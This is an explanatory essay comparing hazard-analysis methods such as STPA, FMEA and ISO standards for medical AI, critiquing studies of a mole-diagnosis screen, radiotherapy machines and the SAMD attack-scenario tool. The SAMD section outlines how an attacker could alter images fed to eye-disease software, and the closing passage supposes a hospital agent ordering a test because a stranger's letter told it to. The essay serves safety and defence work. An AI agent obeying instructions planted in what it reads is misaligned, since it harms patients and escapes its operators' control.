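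Hagiwara and colleagues identified 22 loss scenarios and sorted the causes into limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in the design of the screen, and doctors' trust. They pursued the last two. Their design rule for over-reliance is that the system should encourage doctors to judge its advice critically without driving them to reject it altogether. The screen applies this rule through prompts to reflect and reminders to verify. Each step refers to the one before, so a designer who later wants to remove a reminder can look up which hazard it was meant to prevent.

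A reminder is a weak remedy, however, because it depends on the attention of the same busy doctor. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA of a robot used in breast imaging, recommends both weak and strong remedies. Where automation bias could lead someone to miss an unsafe movement, it recommends encouraging human oversight and adding sensors. Where staff might skip quality control, it recommends that the system block the release of the images until they have done it. A comparable rule for moles would be to hide the software's answer until Dr Evans has recorded her own. This would take longer, and she could still change her mind afterwards, but she would have to look at the mole before seeing the software's answer.

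### A warning on almost every image

Hagiwara and colleagues also wanted the screen to warn doctors when an explanation might be unreliable. Several techniques exist for explaining an image classifier's answer, and they don't always agree. The team compared two techniques that highlight the parts of a photograph that influenced the answer, using 40 photographs and this measure:

agreement = area highlighted by both / area highlighted by at least one

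The average was 0.13. Two other techniques, which rank visual concepts by their importance to the answer, agreed better, averaging 0.70 on a different measure.

The team counts agreement of 0.4 or less as low. The average was 0.13 and the reported variance 0.01, so more than 80 per cent of the photographs must have scored below 0.4, however the scores were distributed. If low agreement between the highlighted areas triggered the warning, doctors would see it for at least four moles in five and would probably learn to dismiss it. In the team's own example, a doctor looks again at a suspicious mole because of a score of 0.363, which is nearly three times the average.

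The study doesn't establish that the software misdiagnoses low-agreement moles more often, either. The researchers inspected some of these cases and found many were visually ambiguous. They acknowledge that all the techniques could agree on a wrong answer. They didn't measure doctors' behaviour or patients' outcomes, so the study shows how to derive a design rule from a loss, but not that the rule protects anybody.

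### Starting from what can break

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is older and much more common in hospitals. A team divides a process into steps, lists what could fail at each step, and scores each failure for how often it occurs (O), how severe its effects are (S) and how hard it is to detect (D), usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

RPN = O × S × D

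A blurred photograph in the mole clinic might score 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. Teams then deal with failures that score above a threshold. The most common threshold in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) was 100. A failure that is very rare (1), deadly (10) and hard to detect (9) would score 90, below that threshold. Of the 26 reviewed studies that used such a threshold, 11 also set a separate one for severity.

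A team that asks what can break might examine the camera, the network and the software and find nothing wrong with Frank's appointment, though an FMEA team can also list "doctor does not check" as a failure. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes an FMEA of a radiotherapy machine in which many of the 20 highest-ranked failures involved staff not reviewing the whole treatment plan. Analysts using STPA have to ask about the timing and context of every decision, which analysts using FMEA may not think to do.

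Medical device makers usually organise this work under *ISO 14971*, the international standard for managing the risks of their products. It requires them to identify hazards both in normal use and when something is faulty, and to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. They estimate each risk from the probability and severity of harm, then reduce unacceptable risks, preferably by making the design safer, otherwise with protective measures, and as a last resort with warnings and training. They must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. Hagiwara and colleagues object that the standard focuses on risks that lead directly to patient harm and so misses much of what happens between doctors and AI. This is only partly fair, since a manufacturer can foresee that busy doctors will rely on its software. The standard does not prescribe one method for finding such hazards, so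 a manufacturer could use STPA.

Carmakers have a standard for systems that cause danger without malfunctioning. *ISO 21448* (2022) covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, while ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. An emergency braking system may have no faults in its camera or software and still not recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in low sun. Engineers following ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, including foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. They classify driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. They then try to discover the unknown hazardous situations and make the known hazardous ones safer, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Frank's missed melanoma would fit this scheme well, but the standard applies only to road vehicles and does not cover deliberate attacks, which other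 standards address.

### Adding an attacker

*STPA-Sec* extends STPA to security. Analysts still work from losses to unsafe control actions, but they also ask how an adversary could cause them. Many medical device makers lack the knowledge of software vulnerabilities that this requires. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates much of the work for one kind of attack, in which somebody feeds false data to a device's AI.

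The user gives SAMD a device's documentation and a diagram of its parts. The tool lists the technologies the device uses, such as Wi-Fi or a particular operating system, and retrieves up to ten of the latest entries for each from a public vulnerability database. A language model then selects the vulnerabilities that could let an attacker alter the data. For each one, it writes a scenario in five stages, from gathering information about the target to the effect on the patient.

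The researchers tried SAMD on five devices that the FDA had cleared: d-Nav, the app that recommends insulin doses, and four others that measure bone density from CT scans, detect diabetic eye disease, assess embryos for fertility treatment, and measure pulse and breathing from video. In one scenario for the eye software, IDx-DR, an attacker gets into a clinic's network, exploits a flaw in a program for viewing medical images, and changes the exposure of the photographs. IDx-DR processes them as usual but gets the severity of the disease wrong, so the doctor may choose the wrong treatment. The manufacturer could check where images come from or advise clinics not to use that viewer.

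SAMD retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57 as useful for such an attack. The researchers read the descriptions of those 57 and agreed that 36 were useful, a precision of 63.2 per cent. To look for any the tool had missed, they checked 22 of the 108 it had rejected and found none that were useful. That is weak reassurance, because if 12 of the 108 had been useful, a random sample of 22 would still have missed them all about one time in 20. The count excluded vulnerabilities older than the latest ten for each technology.

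The scenarios scored 95.3 per cent for accuracy. Two other language models judged them, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The score is the average over the five devices. Four scored 100 per cent and IDx-DR scored 76.5, but the embryo software had only one scenario while IDx-DR had 17. If each scenario is weighted equally, about 32 of the 36 were correct, or 89 per cent.

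The judges assessed whether the steps fitted the device, the vulnerability and the type of attack. Nobody carried out the attacks, and language models may miss the same things as the model whose work they are judging. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results.

Neither figure measures how much safer a device becomes. An accurate scenario can describe an attack that no one would bother with, or one that the manufacturer reads about but never prevents. To measure a reduction in risk, researchers would have to compare how well devices resist attack when their makers have used SAMD and when they have not. The study does provide evidence that the tool saves time. For IDx-DR, it took about three minutes, and the researchers estimate that an analyst would need five and a half hours.

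### Evidence from radiotherapy

Radiotherapy departments have tried both STPA and FMEA, so their analyses might show whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. The review by Hindmarsh and colleagues covers 62 hazard analyses, of which about three quarters used FMEA and six used STPA. The reviewers had hoped to compare the results, but the studies overlapped too little.

A 2016 study by Pawlicki, Leveson and others applied both FMEA and STPA to stereotactic radiosurgery, a precise form of radiotherapy. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes. According to Foote and colleagues, the study concluded that the two methods should not be expected to give the same results, and that STPA helps with new systems whose failures nobody knows yet. This is plausible, but Leveson had invented STPA, and a longer list is not necessarily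 better.

*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the strength of STPA and the problem with long lists. The machine in the study follows a tumour as the patient breathes. In one unsafe control action, a radiation therapist does not enter tracking settings for the individual patient. The machine then uses its default settings, as designed, and may track the tumour badly. The therapist might think the defaults are suitable, or a colleague might have written the settings down in the wrong place. The hospital planned to test how much the settings matter and to write guidance on choosing them.

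This was one of 108 unsafe control actions, which together had 595 causes. The hospital's staff rated 440 of the causes as uninteresting, many because existing checks already dealt with them, and the team worked out remedies for 61. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis.

Foote and colleagues analysed Ethos, a machine that lets staff adjust the treatment plan to a new scan while the patient is on the table. They found 496 unsafe control actions, most of which arose from how people interact with the system. The most common causes were forgetting something, rushing and poor training. The hospital then introduced special training, a team meeting before each treatment and a second physicist's review afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether errors became rarer, because they changed the procedures and the analysis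 at the same time.

Foote and colleagues report that in more than 600 treatment sessions, nobody saw an unsafe action that was missing from their list. When another team compared its FMEA of Ethos with a year of safety reports, it found several failures that it had not predicted. This difference does not show that STPA predicts better, because Foote and colleagues were still working on their list during the first year of treatment and used what they learned. Even if they had completed the list before the first patient arrived, 600 sessions without an unlisted unsafe action would be compatible with a true rate of one in every 200 sessions.

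A fair test would have separate teams analyse the same new system with each method, then compare both lists with several years of incidents. None of these studies did this, so they support only the claim that STPA draws attention to decisions and interactions that a list of failures can leave out.

The results also depend heavily on the analysts. The review lists two earlier STPA studies of Ethos, which found 119 and 18 unsafe control actions, while Foote and colleagues found 496. Much of the difference comes from how broadly each team drew the system and how finely it divided the work, but those choices are also matters of judgement. In the mole study, Hagiwara and colleagues link over-reliance to patient harm, wrong treatment and loss of trust, but not to inaccurate diagnoses, even though Frank got one. Another team would probably have added that link.

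STPA also doesn't estimate how likely or severe a scenario is, so a hospital that can prevent only 61 of 595 causes must choose them by some other criterion. Hindmarsh and colleagues based their choice on what interested the staff, and Foote and colleagues on how easily existing checks would catch the problem.

As with a list of requirements, nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Hagiwara and colleagues accept this, but in the same sentence they say their scenarios cover the full space of failures between doctors and the AI in this workflow. Their five hazards omit the possibility that doctors who use the software for years get worse at diagnosing moles without it, as may happen with software that assists in colonoscopies.

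### Whether design can prevent such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better analysis would ever be enough. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, he argued that accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in systems with two features. Their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand, which he called interactive complexity. The parts are also tightly coupled, so a change in one affects others before anyone can step in. He concluded that people should not build a system with both features if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

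Perrow thought that added safety devices could make a system less safe by making it more complex. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding back-ups and protective devices. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it leads to a collision. Dulac and colleagues agree that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but point out that a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship.

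The mole software gives some support to both sides. Its screen adds a confidence score, an agreement score, prompts and a summary written by a language model, all to help doctors judge the diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that doctors might rely too much on the summary, and that seeing several scores at once could add to their mental load. Perrow had this kind of side effect in mind. But a lifeboat is possible here too. If the clinic photographed every mole again after three months, it might catch Frank's melanoma whatever the reason for missing it the first time, though the delay might harm him.

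Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, objects to the focus on what goes wrong. He calls his alternative *Safety-II* and defines safety as a state in which as many things as possible go right. He sees people's ability to adapt as a resource and argues that investigators should study how everyday work succeeds to understand why it occasionally fails.

Leveson, in *Safety-III*, considers this definition too vague to use. A hospital gets something right when patients enjoy their meals, and a chemical plant does when it meets its daily quota, even if it is also releasing more poison. She also argues that success makes people overconfident in procedures that may be dangerous under new conditions. Dr Evans, for example, trusted the software because it had been right for weeks.

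Leveson's criticism of the definition is convincing, but it doesn't show that studying successful work is useless. If some dermatologists regularly catch the software's mistakes, a designer would want to know how they do it. Leveson wants systems that let people respond flexibly to the unexpected, so she and Hollnagel differ less about people than their labels suggest. Her main evidence that design works is the steep fall in aviation accidents, which she attributes to improvements across the whole system, including its organisations. But aviation changed in many ways over those decades, so we can't tell from the fall how much any one method contributed.

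Some of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Each extra warning about the software may make doctors less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis but more likely to reject a correct one. An analyst can identify both hazards, but somebody still has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth one melanoma found earlier. Dulac and colleagues regard such decisions as partly moral and political, and think engineers can inform but not settle them.

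### Frontier models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems with much wider abilities than a mole classifier. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three different systems: one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin by itself, and one that generates pictures for film storyboards. They found that STPA's steps still work but need adapting, because AI systems differ in how well people can understand them, how independently they act and how varied their output is.

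Even the first step, identifying losses, is harder for some of these systems. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether a generated picture harms anybody. Rismani and colleagues therefore define a loss as the system disregarding or violating something that a stakeholder values. The list of losses can then include an artist's livelihood as well as a patient's life, but the analysts have to decide whose values to include.

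*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It uses the same four questions about each control action and assumes the worst-case environment. At this stage it ignores existing safeguards, so that analysts don't dismiss a danger because they believe somebody has already dealt with it. It found several unsafe control actions for each control action and followed up four as illustrations, without claiming these were the most important.

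The insulin program is the closest of these medical examples to an AI *agent*, a system that takes actions without a person approving each one. For a hospital agent that reads letters and orders tests, the control action would be "orders a test". In the third step, the analyst would find the case in which the agent orders a test because a stranger wrote a letter telling it to, and in the fourth would ask why the agent treated the letter as an instruction. That question is harder to answer for an agent than for a doctor, because an analyst can ask Dr Evans what she believed about Frank's mole, but nobody can yet reliably determine what a large model represents as true.
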